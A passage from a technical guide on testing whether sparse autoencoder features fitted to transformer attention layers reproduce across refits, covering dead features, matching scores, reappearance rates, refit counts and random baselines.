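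In real language models the evidence is indirect, since nobody knows the true features. Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms of the sum account for a head's attention, as they should if singular vectors align with features and only a few features drive that attention. For heads in Pythia-160M that take part in the IOI task, they measured how far the attended token's score exceeded the average of the others. One to four singular vectors typically accounted for the whole difference, and this sparsity disappeared when the researchers randomly rotated the vectors. The largest contributions often came from terms with the smallest singular values, so keeping only the first few terms of the decomposition could discard the ones that matter.

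Refitting can't test these features because the decomposition has no random start, so a second run on the same weights gives the same directions whether or not they mean anything. A useful test has to vary the transformer itself, for example by comparing checkpoints.

### Low effective rank and dead features

SAEs fitted to the attention output have a further difficulty: the activations make little use of many of the available dimensions. Wang and colleagues measure this with the effective rank. They collect 10 million activation vectors, subtract the mean, and compute the singular values $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_r$ of the resulting matrix. They then turn these into shares and take the exponential of the entropy:

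$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \mathrm{erank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \ln p_k\Big).$$

Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2. If one is three times the other, their shares of the total are 0.75 and 0.25 and the effective rank is about 1.75.

The attention output of the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B has an effective rank of about 2,523 out of 4,096, or 62%. Wang and colleagues report about 60% for attention outputs in general and about 90% for MLP outputs and the residual stream. In all their examples, the attention output's effective rank is lower than the MLP output's, but it is not always lower than the residual stream's. On computer code, the residual stream of Qwen3-8B had an effective rank of 2,000, compared with 2,410 for the attention output.

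Part of the loss of rank comes from the output projection. For a unit direction $e$ in the residual stream, let $v = W_O e$. The variance of the attention output along $e$ is then

$$\mathrm{Var}(o_t \cdot e) = \mathrm{Var}\Big(z_t \cdot \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}\Big)\, \lVert v \rVert^2.$$

The variance of the attention output $o_t$ in a given direction depends on how much the concatenated head outputs $z_t$ vary in the matching direction and how much the projection $W_O$ stretches or shrinks that direction. A direction that $W_O$ shrinks tenfold keeps only a hundredth of its variance. Wang and colleagues found that the projection compresses the head outputs into fewer dimensions. Low rank should therefore be less of a problem for a dictionary fitted to $z_t$, though their experiments on dead features used $o_t$.

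Those experiments compared dictionaries of different sizes and sparsity levels on Llama-3.1-8B. The table gives the share of dead features for the middle layer.

| Site | L0 | 16,384 features | 32,768 features | 65,536 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 32 | 69% | 80% | 87% |
| Attention output | 64 | 42% | 55% | 67% |
| Attention output | 128 | 15% | 26% | 37% |
| Residual stream | 32 | 27% | 46% | 61% |
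| Residual stream | 64 | 2% | 8% | 19% |
| Residual stream | 128 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% |

A plausible explanation is that randomly initialised features often point in directions where the activations hardly vary, so they never become active. But low rank can't be the only cause. The residual stream has nearly the same effective rank in layers 7, 15 and 23, yet the largest dictionaries with an L0 of 32 had 17%, 61% and 1% dead features in those layers, respectively. Wang and colleagues describe the link as a correlation and leave the mechanism open.

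Active subspace initialisation reduces the number of dead features by changing only the starting point of training. It computes the singular vectors of the activations, keeps the leading ones (768 of 4,096 in most experiments), and projects the random decoder directions onto the space they span. The encoder starts as the transpose of the decoder. In a dictionary with 32,768 features and an L0 of 50, this reduced the number of dead features from about 16,100 to 4. An established alternative, which adds a loss term to push dead features back into use, left 55 dead features.

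With a million features, the new initialisation alone left more dead features than the extra loss term did. The reduction from 87% to below 1% came from combining it with SparseAdam, an optimiser that updates a feature only when that feature receives a gradient. Ordinary optimisers keep adjusting the momentum of inactive features, which can cause a harmful jump when one fires. The initialisation also helped little when training began with many active features and gradually reduced their number. In a blind rating, Wang and colleagues found that features trained with and without the initialisation did not differ significantly in how consistent their meanings were.

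The method starts every refit in the same data-determined subspace, which could raise agreement between runs in stability tests even if the runs learn no more real structure. A random baseline therefore has to use the same initialisation, especially because low rank alone increases chance similarities.

### Fixing size and sparsity

Researchers should choose a dictionary's size and sparsity before they check how well its refits agree. If they try several settings and report the most stable one, some of its apparent stability will be luck. Wang and colleagues measured dead features across sizes and sparsity levels, not agreement between runs. Their results can help researchers choose a workable dictionary, but they don't show which setting is most stable.

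There is no accepted target for L0. Kissane and colleagues generally aimed for about 20 active features and 80% of the loss recovered, in line with earlier work on MLP layers, but they say it isn't clear what the target should be. Larger models may need more active features. Their dictionary for one layer of Gemma-2B had an L0 of 90 and recovered only 75% of the loss. A workable rule is to decide in advance how much extra loss is acceptable and choose the smallest L0 that keeps the loss within that limit. But in the table above, lowering L0 from 128 to 32 roughly triples the share of dead features in a 32,768-feature dictionary of the attention output.

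A dictionary that is too small has to merge features. Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of features of the form "this token comes next by induction" in a small model with a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Their dictionary had only 16,384 entries, and they suspected that the missing features showed up as mixtures of others. However, at an L0 of 32, quadrupling the dictionary from 16,384 to 65,536 features raises the number of live features only from about 5,100 to 8,400. The live count is therefore the figure to report, along with the cut-off used to define it, because a feature that fires once in a million tokens is dead by Kissane's cut-off of 100,000 inputs but alive by Wang's of 10 million.

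One training run per setting is usually enough for this search. In Wang's 32,768-feature dictionaries with standard initialisation, the normalised reconstruction error was 0.3337 with a standard deviation of 0.0001 over three seeds, and the number of dead features varied by less than 1%. As in the circle example, runs with similar errors and dead-feature counts may still have learned different features.

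Once the search is over, the site, size, sparsity rule, initialisation, optimiser, amount of training data and dead-feature cut-off should stay the same for the anchor dictionary and every refit. It is also worth planning to repeat the whole test at half and double the chosen size. If a feature reappears reliably at one size but vanishes at the others, the result may reflect the dictionary more than the attention layer.

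## Refitting the dictionary and measuring agreement

After fixing the settings, a researcher trains an anchor dictionary and several refits, then looks for each anchor feature in every refit. The matching rule determines whether a feature counts as found, and the meaning of the count depends on how many refits there are and how they differ from the anchor.

### Choosing what varies

Most published studies vary only the random initial weights, not the order or choice of training data. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained their dictionaries on the same data in the same order, and Gerasimov and colleagues also fixed the order. Agreement between such runs shows that a feature doesn't depend on the initial weights, but the feature could still depend on a few texts used in every run.

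To check for that, we have to resample the data, and we should resample whole documents because tokens from one document share a topic, names and formatting. Attention head outputs are related even more directly, since the outputs at two positions in a text are weighted sums of many of the same value vectors.

Suppose a feature fires 500 times in the training data, always in one of three documents that quote the same licence. A random half of the tokens would contain about 250 of these firings, so the feature would probably reappear in the refitted dictionary. A random half of the documents would miss all three one time in eight. Resampling documents can therefore reveal that the feature depends on these three documents, which resampling tokens will almost never do.

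One way to refit the dictionary is to split the documents into two halves and fit a dictionary to each. The halves have no documents in common, but each fit gets only half the data. The other way is to fit each dictionary to a bootstrap sample, which is drawn with replacement until it has as many documents as the original set. This keeps the amount of data the same, but each sample contains only about 63% of the distinct documents. Two such samples have about 40% of the original documents in common, so some of the agreement between their dictionaries will come from that shared text.

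It is best to run one set of refits with new random weights on the same documents and another with new random weights on new documents. If a feature reappears in the first set but not the second, the data sample is the likely cause. The second set needs new weights too, since a shared random start can raise agreement by itself.

### Matching features and scoring the match

The order of features in a dictionary is arbitrary, so feature 12 in one run need not correspond to feature 12 in another. Most methods compare decoder directions by cosine similarity, which for unit vectors is the dot product. The anchor's directions are denoted $d_i$ and a refit's $d'_j$, with $m$ features in each dictionary.

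Nearest-neighbour matching takes the most similar refit feature for each anchor feature. Averaging these similarities gives the mean maximum cosine similarity:

$$s_i = \max_j\; d_i \cdot d'_j, \qquad \mathrm{MMCS} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} s_i.$$

Several anchor features can have the same nearest neighbour, and swapping the two dictionaries can change the score. One-to-one matching allows each refit feature to be used only once. The Hungarian algorithm finds the pairing $\pi$ with the highest total similarity, and the average over that pairing is the PW-MCC that Song and colleagues propose as a standard measure:

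$$\text{PW-MCC} = \frac{1}{m}\,\max_{\pi} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \left| d_i \cdot d'_{\pi(i)} \right|.$$

Both scores describe a whole dictionary. To judge a single feature we need its reappearance rate over $N$ refits, where $s_i^{(n)}$ is the feature's nearest-neighbour similarity in refit $n$ and $\theta$ is a threshold, usually 0.7:

$$\hat p_i = \frac{1}{N}\,\#\{\,n : s_i^{(n)} \ge \theta\,\}.$$

A small example shows how far the scores can differ. The anchor has features $a_1, a_2, a_3$ and the refit has $b_1, b_2, b_3$. The table gives the cosine similarities between them.

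| | $b_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | $b_2 = (0, 0, 1)$ | $b_3 = (0, -1, 0)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1 = (1, 0, 0)$ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2 = (0.8, 0.6, 0)$ | 0.8 | 0 | −0.6 |
| $a_3 = (0, 0, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Nearest-neighbour matching assigns $b_1$ to both $a_1$ and $a_2$. The highest similarities are 1, 0.8 and 1, so the MMCS is 0.93 and all three anchor features pass the 0.7 threshold. Matching from the refit to the anchor instead gives highest similarities of 1, 1 and 0, and an MMCS of 0.67. The best one-to-one pairing joins $a_2$ to $b_3$ at an absolute similarity of 0.6, so the PW-MCC is 0.87 and only two of the three pairs pass the threshold.

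The absolute value is questionable here. Song and colleagues use it because their definition of equivalent dictionaries allows a feature to change sign. But the activations in a standard SAE can't be negative, so $b_3$, which points partly away from $a_2$, can't replace it. If we keep the signs, the best pairing matches $a_2$ with $b_1$ and $a_1$ with $b_3$, for an average of 0.6. This gives $a_1$ a score of zero even though the refit contains an exact copy of it.

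One-to-one matching maximises total agreement across the dictionary, so it sometimes gives a feature a worse match than the best one available. Nearest-neighbour matching with signs is therefore safer for deciding which features to keep, as long as we also check for anchor features that share a match.

The choice of matching method has made little difference so far with real dictionaries. When Gerasimov and colleagues switched from nearest-neighbour to one-to-one matching, 98% of the features matched by either method were matched by both. Paulo and Belrose also found almost the same share of matching features with both methods. One-to-one matching takes much longer for large dictionaries because its running time grows with the cube of the number of features. Song and colleagues needed a few hours on a multi-core processor to compare two dictionaries of 65,536 features.

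Decoder directions show what a feature writes, but not when it fires. Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule that matches the dictionaries twice, once by encoder directions and once by decoder directions. They count a feature as shared only if both matchings pair it with the same counterpart and both similarities are at least 0.7.

The output projection $W_O$ can change the cosine similarity between features in a dictionary of concatenated head outputs. For example, the directions $(0.6, 0.8)$ and $(0.6, -0.8)$ have a similarity of −0.28. If $W_O$ shrinks the second coordinate tenfold and leaves the first alone, they become $(0.6, 0.08)$ and $(0.6, -0.08)$, with a similarity of 0.97. The two features look unrelated in the head outputs but have nearly the same effect on the rest of the model. It helps to compute the similarity both before and after the projection, and to decide in advance which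 one counts.

### How many features reappear in real dictionaries

Paulo and Belrose first compared two TopK dictionaries with 32,768 features each, trained on the output of an MLP layer in Pythia-160M. The features fell into two groups, those with a close match in the other dictionary and those with no real counterpart. By the strict rule, the two dictionaries shared 42% of their features. For dictionaries with 131,000 features, trained on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B, the share was 30%.

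They then trained seven more dictionaries on the Pythia layer. About 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had the same 42% chance of a match in each dictionary, only about 1% would have gone unmatched in all eight. Features must therefore differ widely in how reliably they reappear, which an average over the dictionary does not show.

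Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK dictionaries, each with 16,384 features and 64 active at a time, on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. They used one dictionary as the anchor and compared it with the other 95. Many features reappeared in nearly every refit, a smaller group reappeared in almost none, and relatively few lay in between. The average reappearance rate was about 0.75.

They call a feature stable if its rate is at least 0.95, which here means a match in at least 91 of the 95 refits. They call it unstable if its rate is at most 0.05, which means a match in no more than four. The next table compares types of SAE at the same layer and dictionary size.

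| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 91 | 0.856 | 0.6% | 76.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 48 | 0.882 | 8.0% | 56.0% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 0.876 | 2.8% | 71.6% |
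| JumpReLU | 29 | 0.841 | 4.9% | 62.4% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary to work at several sparsity levels at once. Differences of a few percentage points in this table shouldn't carry much weight, because elsewhere the same paper gives 8.0% unstable and 44.7% stable features for TopK dictionaries of the same size at the same layer.

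In the TopK rows, increasing the number of active features improves reconstruction but reduces stability. Paulo and Belrose saw the same effect of $k$ on MLP activations. They also found that larger dictionaries share a smaller proportion of their features, but Gerasimov and colleagues got mixed results. Increasing the dictionary size from 16,384 to 65,536 features cut the unstable share from 22% to 9% at layer 4 of GPT-2 but raised it from 6% to 47% at layer 7 of Pythia-160M. A reappearance rate measured at one dictionary size therefore may not hold at another.

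### What the unstable features do

Gerasimov and colleagues tested whether unstable features contribute most of a dictionary's effect, in which case discarding them would leave little to study. They masked features by setting their activations to zero, using a random set of stable features and, separately, a random set of unstable features four times as large. They repeated the draw ten times for each set size. The larger set compensates for unstable features firing less often, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44% for stable ones. At these average rates, the masked unstable features fire about 1.6 times as often in total as the masked stable ones.

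Masking the unstable features hardly changed the explained variance and only modestly worsened the model's predictions. Masking the stable features harmed both much more. The test measures average performance on ordinary text, so an unstable feature could still matter a lot in the rare contexts where it fires.

Stable and unstable features also respond to different things. Among features with reasonably accurate automatic descriptions, the word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features and 11% of those of stable features. The word "phrase" appeared in 4% of the descriptions for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. Typical unstable features fire on words that begin with "Tor" or "Tro", while a typical stable feature fires on "so as to" and similar expressions of purpose.

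Screening by reappearance rate could therefore remove rare features tied to particular tokens. This matters for attention, where Kissane and colleagues found hundreds of induction features that each predict one specific token. The masking experiment used the residual stream, so we can only guess whether those features would be unstable.

A feature can have a sensible description without being reproducible. Paulo and Belrose had a language model describe each feature, then scored how well the description predicted where the feature fires. Features found in more dictionaries scored higher on average, but many that appeared in only one also scored well. One of these fires on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its best counterpart in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and an unrelated meaning. If a feature rarely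 reappears, that is a reason to be careful about calling it a basic unit of the model, even when the pattern it picks out is real.

### Does agreement mean the features are right?

With real activations we can't compare a dictionary with the truth. Song and colleagues approach the question through theory and synthetic data.

The uniqueness theorem from the first section applies to dictionaries that never produce the same vector from two different sets of $k$ activations. Song and colleagues show that a TopK SAE meets this condition if it passes a round-trip test, in which decoding any set of $k$ activations and encoding the resulting vector must return the original activations. If two different sets decoded to the same vector, the encoder could return only one of them, so the other would fail the test.

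In practice we can measure round-trip error and reconstruction error, but we can't check whether the data contain enough different combinations of true features. As in the circle example, any $2k$ decoder directions must be linearly independent, so $2k$ can't exceed the number of dimensions. A dictionary for a single 64-dimensional head can therefore have at most 32 features active at once.

In the synthetic tests, Song and colleagues generated data from a known set of features and measured how well each dictionary recovered them, using the same one-to-one score as PW-MCC. In the simplest test, 16 true features lay in 8 dimensions, three were active at a time, and the dictionary also had 16 entries. TopK dictionaries scored 0.97 and L1 dictionaries 0.63. Agreement between runs followed a similar curve to the recovery score during training and ended at a comparable value. Even unrelated directions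 can be fairly similar in so few dimensions, so 0.63 is weaker evidence of recovery than it may seem.

The link between recovery and agreement weakens when the dictionary has the wrong size. With 160 entries for 80 true features, recovery was 0.95 but agreement between runs was only 0.77. The dictionaries contained several near-copies of each true feature, and different runs ended up with different copies. With 80 entries for 800 true features, recovery was 0.75 and agreement was 0.60. Low agreement can therefore come from a dictionary that is either too large or too small.

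Choosing the wrong sparsity $k$ also makes it harder to recover the true features. In a test with eight true features active at a time, recovery was best at $k = 8$, fell sharply for smaller $k$ and declined slowly for larger $k$. Song and colleagues suggest setting $k$ to 1.2 to 1.5 times the best guess. But this test put eight active features in eight dimensions, where the theorem can't hold, and nobody knows the true number of active features in an attention layer.

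Rare features are harder to recover. When some groups of true features appeared much more often than others, the common groups took a disproportionate share of the dictionary. Real dictionaries show a similar pattern. In two TopK dictionaries of Pythia-160M's residual stream, the 127 rarest matched pairs had an average similarity of 0.51, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most frequent. A rare feature may therefore fail to reappear because the dictionary has no room for it, even if the model uses it.

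### Are L1 or TopK dictionaries more stable?

Studies disagree about whether L1 or TopK dictionaries are more stable. In the table from Gerasimov and colleagues, L1 dictionaries are by far the most stable. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1 than with TopK on GPT-2, even at similar sparsity. Song and colleagues found the opposite on the residual streams of Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. The table gives their PW-MCC scores.

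| SAE type | Pythia-160M, layer 8 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| BatchTopK | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| Gated | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Matryoshka BatchTopK | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| P-Anneal | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| JumpReLU | 0.49 | 0.74 |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.47 | 0.57 |

Gated SAEs determine whether a feature is active separately from how active it is. Matryoshka SAEs nest smaller dictionaries inside larger ones, and P-Anneal changes the form of the sparsity penalty during training.

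Dead features probably explain part of the disagreement. Song and colleagues report that their L1 dictionaries contain many dead or very rare features, which have almost no similarity between runs and pull the average down. Gerasimov and colleagues trained with an extra loss term that brings dead features back into use. Fewer than 1% of their L1 features were unstable, so few can have been dead.

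The scores may also depend on the range of settings tried. For each type of SAE, Song and colleagues reported the sparsity setting with the highest PW-MCC. On Pythia, the best L1 penalty was the strongest they tried and the best $k$ for TopK was the smallest, so a stronger penalty or a smaller $k$ might have scored higher.

Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that the L1 penalty itself makes dictionaries more stable, because an additional constraint leaves fewer equally good solutions. They also note that L1 dictionaries reconstruct less well at the same sparsity. In their table, the L1 dictionary with an L0 of 91 and the TopK dictionary with an L0 of 32 both explain about 86% of the variance. A larger share of the L1 dictionary's features are stable (76% versus 62%), but it needs nearly three times as many active features.

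These results don't show which type is best for attention. The JumpReLU score rose from 0.49 to 0.74 between two models, so the ranking may not carry over to another kind of activation. Dead features, which are more common in attention dictionaries, can also pull down the average score. If 55% of features were dead, as in one of Wang's attention-output dictionaries, and live features matched at 0.8 and dead ones at 0.2, the average would be 0.47, far below the score for live features. Researchers should score live features separately, using a cut-off chosen in advance, and report how many there are.

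### Agreement across different amounts of data

In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens and compared each with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was often close to the reference even with the smaller amounts of data. The features took much more data to settle, as these results for the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B show. A feature has the "same counterpart" if encoder and decoder matching pick the same reference feature. It is "shared" if its encoder and decoder similarities to that feature also both exceed 0.7.

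| Tokens | BatchTopK: same counterpart | BatchTopK: shared | L1: same counterpart | L1: shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 76% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 83% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 85% | 47% |

At 5 million tokens, 67% of BatchTopK features already had a recognisable counterpart, but only 2% met the strict rule, which requires the two features to point in nearly the same direction. The agreement a study reports therefore depends heavily on which rule it uses.

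It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from the data. Ghosh and colleagues describe the number of training steps as fixed, but also write that training uses each activation only once. With their batches of 2,048 activations, 5 million tokens last about 2,400 steps and 500 million last about 244,000. If the small runs were that short, they ended before completing the 5,000-step phase that gradually introduces sparsity, and some of the mismatch would come from unfinished training.

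The comparison doesn't replace a test with resampled documents either, because Ghosh and colleagues kept a random fraction of the activations from each new batch of text, so even the smallest sample drew on a wide range of documents. In two of their three example pairs, the matched features have the same position in both dictionaries, which suggests that the runs also shared a random start.

The paper includes a theorem about when reduced-data and full-data dictionaries converge to the same features. More data is enough for them to converge only if training finds the best solution and that solution is unique up to the order of the features. In the circle example, the best solution isn't unique, so no amount of data would make two runs agree.

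When documents are resampled, each refit needs about as much data as the anchor. If the refits get half the data, agreement could drop because the sample is smaller rather than because the dictionary depends on particular documents. A fair comparison would train the anchor on a half-sized sample as well.

### What carries over to attention

All the agreement scores above come from residual-stream or MLP activations. Wang compared the reconstruction errors and dead-feature counts of three seeds on the attention output, but not the features themselves.

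The procedure works for any activations, but agreement may be lower for attention outputs, which produce more dead features and have a low effective rank. With fewer dimensions in use, different sets of directions can more easily reconstruct the data equally well. A dictionary of $z_t$ might be more stable than one of $o_t$, because the output projection has not yet compressed $z_t$. A direct test would fit both dictionaries to the same layer, with the same documents and random seeds, and compare the reappearance rates of their live features.

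### How many refits are enough

A feature with a true reappearance rate of 0.75 has a $0.75^4 \approx 0.32$ chance of reappearing in all of four independent refits, so about 320 out of 1,000 such features would do so. The table shows how this changes with more refits. The last column gives $0.05^{1/N}$, the lowest true rate compatible, at 95% confidence, with a feature reappearing in every one of $N$ refits.

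| Refits | Chance that a 0.75 feature reappears in all | Standard error at a rate of 0.75 | Lowest rate compatible with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32% | 0.22 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 6% | 0.14 | 0.74 |
| 20 | 0.3% | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| 59 | under 0.001% | 0.06 | 0.95 |

If a feature reappears in all four refits, we still can't rule out that it is missing from half of all dictionaries. To show that it reappears at least 95% of the time, we would need to find it in all of 59 refits. The problem is smaller if few features have intermediate reappearance rates, as in the GPT-2 dictionaries of Gerasimov and colleagues, because most features that reappear in every refit are then stable. An attention dictionary may have more features with intermediate rates.

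Song and colleagues say that two or three runs are enough for a stable estimate of the mean PW-MCC. This is consistent with the table because their score averages over thousands of features, so much of the random variation cancels out. Two runs may be enough to estimate that a dictionary scores about 0.8, but not to predict which of its features will appear in a third run.

Comparing every pair of dictionaries doesn't solve the problem. Five refits give ten pairs, but each refit appears in four of them. Suppose four refits agree with each other at 0.8, and the fifth went badly and agrees with each of them at only 0.6. Six pairs then score 0.8 and four score 0.6, for an average of 0.72. Treating the ten scores as independent gives a standard error of 0.03, but they aren't independent, because all four low scores come from the same bad refit.

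A better estimate leaves out one refit at a time and recalculates the average, a method called the jackknife. Without the bad run the average is 0.80, and without any one of the others it is 0.70. The jackknife formula turns these five averages into a standard error:

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{n-1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar s_{-i} - \bar s\right)^2} = \sqrt{\tfrac{4}{5}\,(0.08^2 + 4 \times 0.02^2)} = 0.08,$$

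where $n = 5$ is the number of refits, $\bar s_{-i}$ is the average without refit $i$, and $\bar s$ is the average of these five values, 0.72. The uncertainty is more than twice what the ten pairs suggested.

For a single anchor feature, each refit provides one observation, however many pairs there are. The anchor is also a random draw, so Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their count with five different anchors to see how much the distribution changed. For attention heads, it is reasonable to start with five refits to estimate overall agreement and see whether many features have intermediate rates. Decisions about individual features need 10 to 20 refits, and a feature absent from one or two of them should be reported with its measured rate, not labeled "stable".

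## Setting a random baseline

An average nearest-neighbour similarity of 0.38 between two dictionaries would be clear agreement if they covered a whole layer, but unrelated random directions give the same score in small dictionaries of a single head. A random baseline is needed to distinguish these cases, and what a score above the baseline means depends on which baseline is used.

These four random baselines are ordered roughly from easiest to hardest to beat. Random directions control only for the number of features and dimensions. Directions drawn from the covariance of the activations also control for the shape of the data. Dictionaries fitted to an untrained transformer also control for the statistics of text and the SAE's own training. SAEs with some parts frozen at random values test whether a high evaluation score depends on what the SAE learned.

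### Random directions

Take one anchor feature and a refit whose $m$ directions are all random. To make a random unit vector, draw $d$ independent standard normal numbers $g_1, \dots, g_d$ and divide by the length of the result. We can rotate the space so that the anchor lies along the first axis, which changes no angles. The cosine similarity is then just the first coordinate,

$$\cos = \frac{g_1}{\lVert g \rVert} \approx \frac{g_1}{\sqrt d},$$

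because the length of $g$ is close to $\sqrt d$ when there are many dimensions. A single random similarity is therefore roughly normal, with mean zero and standard deviation $1/\sqrt d$. For 768 dimensions that is 0.036.

The nearest of the $m$ directions has a similarity equal to the largest of $m$ normal draws, divided by $\sqrt d$. To estimate the largest draw, we look for the level $b$ that one draw in $m$ exceeds on average. The tail of the normal distribution above $b$ is about $e^{-b^2/2}/(b\sqrt{2\pi})$, so

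$$\frac{b^2}{2} + \ln b + \tfrac12 \ln 2\pi = \ln m.$$

Ignoring the two smaller terms on the left gives $b \approx L = \sqrt{2 \ln m}$. Putting them back lowers $b$ by $(\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi)/(2L)$. The average maximum lies slightly above $b$, by $\gamma/L$, where $\gamma \approx 0.577$ is Euler's constant. The expected best similarity is then

$$\mathbb{E}[s] \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt d}\left(L - \frac{\ln\ln m + \ln 4\pi - 2\gamma}{2L}\right).$$

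With 16,384 features, $L$ is 4.41 and the correction is 0.41, which leaves 3.99. Dividing by $\sqrt{768} = 27.7$ gives 0.144. The table compares this value with two other cases.

| Dictionary | $d$ | $m$ | First term only | With correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 768 | 16,384 | 0.159 | 0.144 |
| Whole layer, 60% of dimensions in use | 461 | 16,384 | 0.205 | 0.186 |
| Single head | 64 | 512 | 0.442 | 0.385 |

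The second row uses the effective rank of about 60% that Wang and colleagues report for attention outputs. The formula slightly overestimates the baseline in low dimensions because it approximates a cosine, which can't exceed one, with an unbounded normal variable. For the single head, the exact distribution gives about 0.37.

The threshold of 0.7 for reappearance rates is far above all of these values. Even in the single-head dictionary, the chance that any of the 512 random directions reaches 0.7 is about two in a hundred million. With 16,384 features, the average best match would reach 0.7 only if all the directions lay in a subspace of about 25 dimensions. Random directions are therefore a useful baseline for averages such as MMCS, but they are very easy to beat on a reappearance rate at 0.7.

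### A separate baseline for each score

*Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning* (Liu, ICML workshop, 2026) derives a baseline from the same kind of calculation. The predicted values are within 0.03% of measured random baselines for 128 to 1,024 dimensions. The paper reports MMCS as a multiple of chance. TopK dictionaries for a small transformer with 128 dimensions, trained on arithmetic modulo 113, reached an MMCS of 0.73 after long training. This is 2.44 times chance, so chance was about 0.30. Dictionaries of several sizes for layer 21 of Pythia-410M, which has 1,024 dimensions, reached 4.3 to 4.7 times chance.

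By these multiples, the Pythia dictionaries look almost twice as reproducible, but their raw similarity was lower. Liu's largest Pythia dictionary had ten times as many features as the effective rank, or at most 10,240. The formula gives a chance similarity of at most 0.12 at that size, so 4.7 times chance is less than 0.6. The highest possible multiple also depends on the dimension. When chance is 0.30, even identical dictionaries score only 3.3 times chance.

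A fairer comparison reports the raw score $s$, the baseline $s_0$, and the share of the possible improvement,

$$\frac{s - s_0}{1 - s_0}.$$

For the arithmetic transformer, the baseline-adjusted score is $(0.73 - 0.30)/(1 - 0.30) = 0.61$. This score is based on an average, which a few perfect matches and many mediocre ones can produce, so it doesn't give the share of features that match.

The random baseline depends on both the score and the dictionary. PW-MCC ignores signs, which gives each feature twice as many directions to match. It also requires one-to-one pairs, which rules out some of the best matches. Ignoring signs has little effect in large dictionaries. For 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, it raises the expected nearest-neighbour similarity from 0.144 to 0.150.

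In small dictionaries, chance alone can produce a seemingly good score. With 16 random directions in 8 dimensions, the average nearest-neighbour similarity is about 0.68 when we ignore signs, and one-to-one matching lowers it to roughly 0.6. The simplest synthetic test by Song and colleagues used a dictionary of this size, so its L1 score of 0.63 is close to chance.

*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* makes this a general rule, comparing every stability score with a random-dictionary baseline computed for that score. It also treats comparisons between pairs of seeds as dependent, since five refits produce ten pairs but not ten independent results. When compute was limited, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity of decoder directions was still within 1.5% of chance. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility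 in Sparse Autoencoders* has the same abstract, so the two titles count as one piece of evidence.

The paper recommends reporting four things together: reconstruction, calibrated decoder matching, agreement of activations on new text, and a check against ground truth or a downstream task. Activation agreement needs its own baseline because chance overlap depends on how often the features fire. Two features that each fire on half of all tokens will both fire on a quarter of them by chance, but this falls to one token in a million if each fires on one in a thousand.

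### Matching the covariance of the activations

Real activations vary more in some directions than in others, and dictionaries tend to put their features where the variation is. Two dictionaries can then resemble each other more than uniform random directions would, even if they share no features. To account for this, we can draw the random directions from the activations' own covariance:

1. Collect activations from the site where the dictionary was fitted, and estimate their covariance matrix $\Sigma$.
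2. Draw $m$ vectors from a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$, and scale each to length one.
3. Match the anchor's features to these vectors with the same rule and threshold as for a real refit.
4. Repeat with new draws to see how much the result varies.

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, drew random directions in this way, using a covariance estimated from 100,000 tokens of text, and built dictionaries that kept those directions fixed. On the residual stream of Gemma-2-2B, these dictionaries explained 57% of the variance, compared with 43% for dictionaries whose fixed directions were drawn uniformly.

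We can also estimate the effect on chance similarity. If $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ are the variances along the principal axes, two vectors drawn from the covariance have a cosine with variance of about $\sum_k \lambda_k^2 / (\sum_k \lambda_k)^2$. In the random-direction formula we can therefore replace $d$ by

$$d_{\text{cov}} = \frac{\left(\sum_k \lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k \lambda_k^2}.$$

$d_{\text{cov}}$ is generally smaller than the effective rank used by Wang and colleagues, which is based on the entropy of the singular values and so gives less weight to the directions with the largest variance. Suppose 100 of 768 dimensions have a variance of 9 and the other 668 have a variance of 1. The effective rank is about 689, which makes the activations look almost full-rank, but $d_{\text{cov}}$ is about 280. For 16,384 features, the expected best similarity is 0.15 using the effective rank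 and 0.24 using $d_{\text{cov}}$. The value of 0.19 for an attention output with 60% effective rank is therefore probably too low.

The baseline also differs between features. In the same example, an anchor feature along a high-variance axis has an expected best-match similarity of about 0.30, compared with only 0.10 for one along a low-variance axis. A feature's similarity to its nearest match should therefore be compared with that feature's baseline, not just with the dictionary average.

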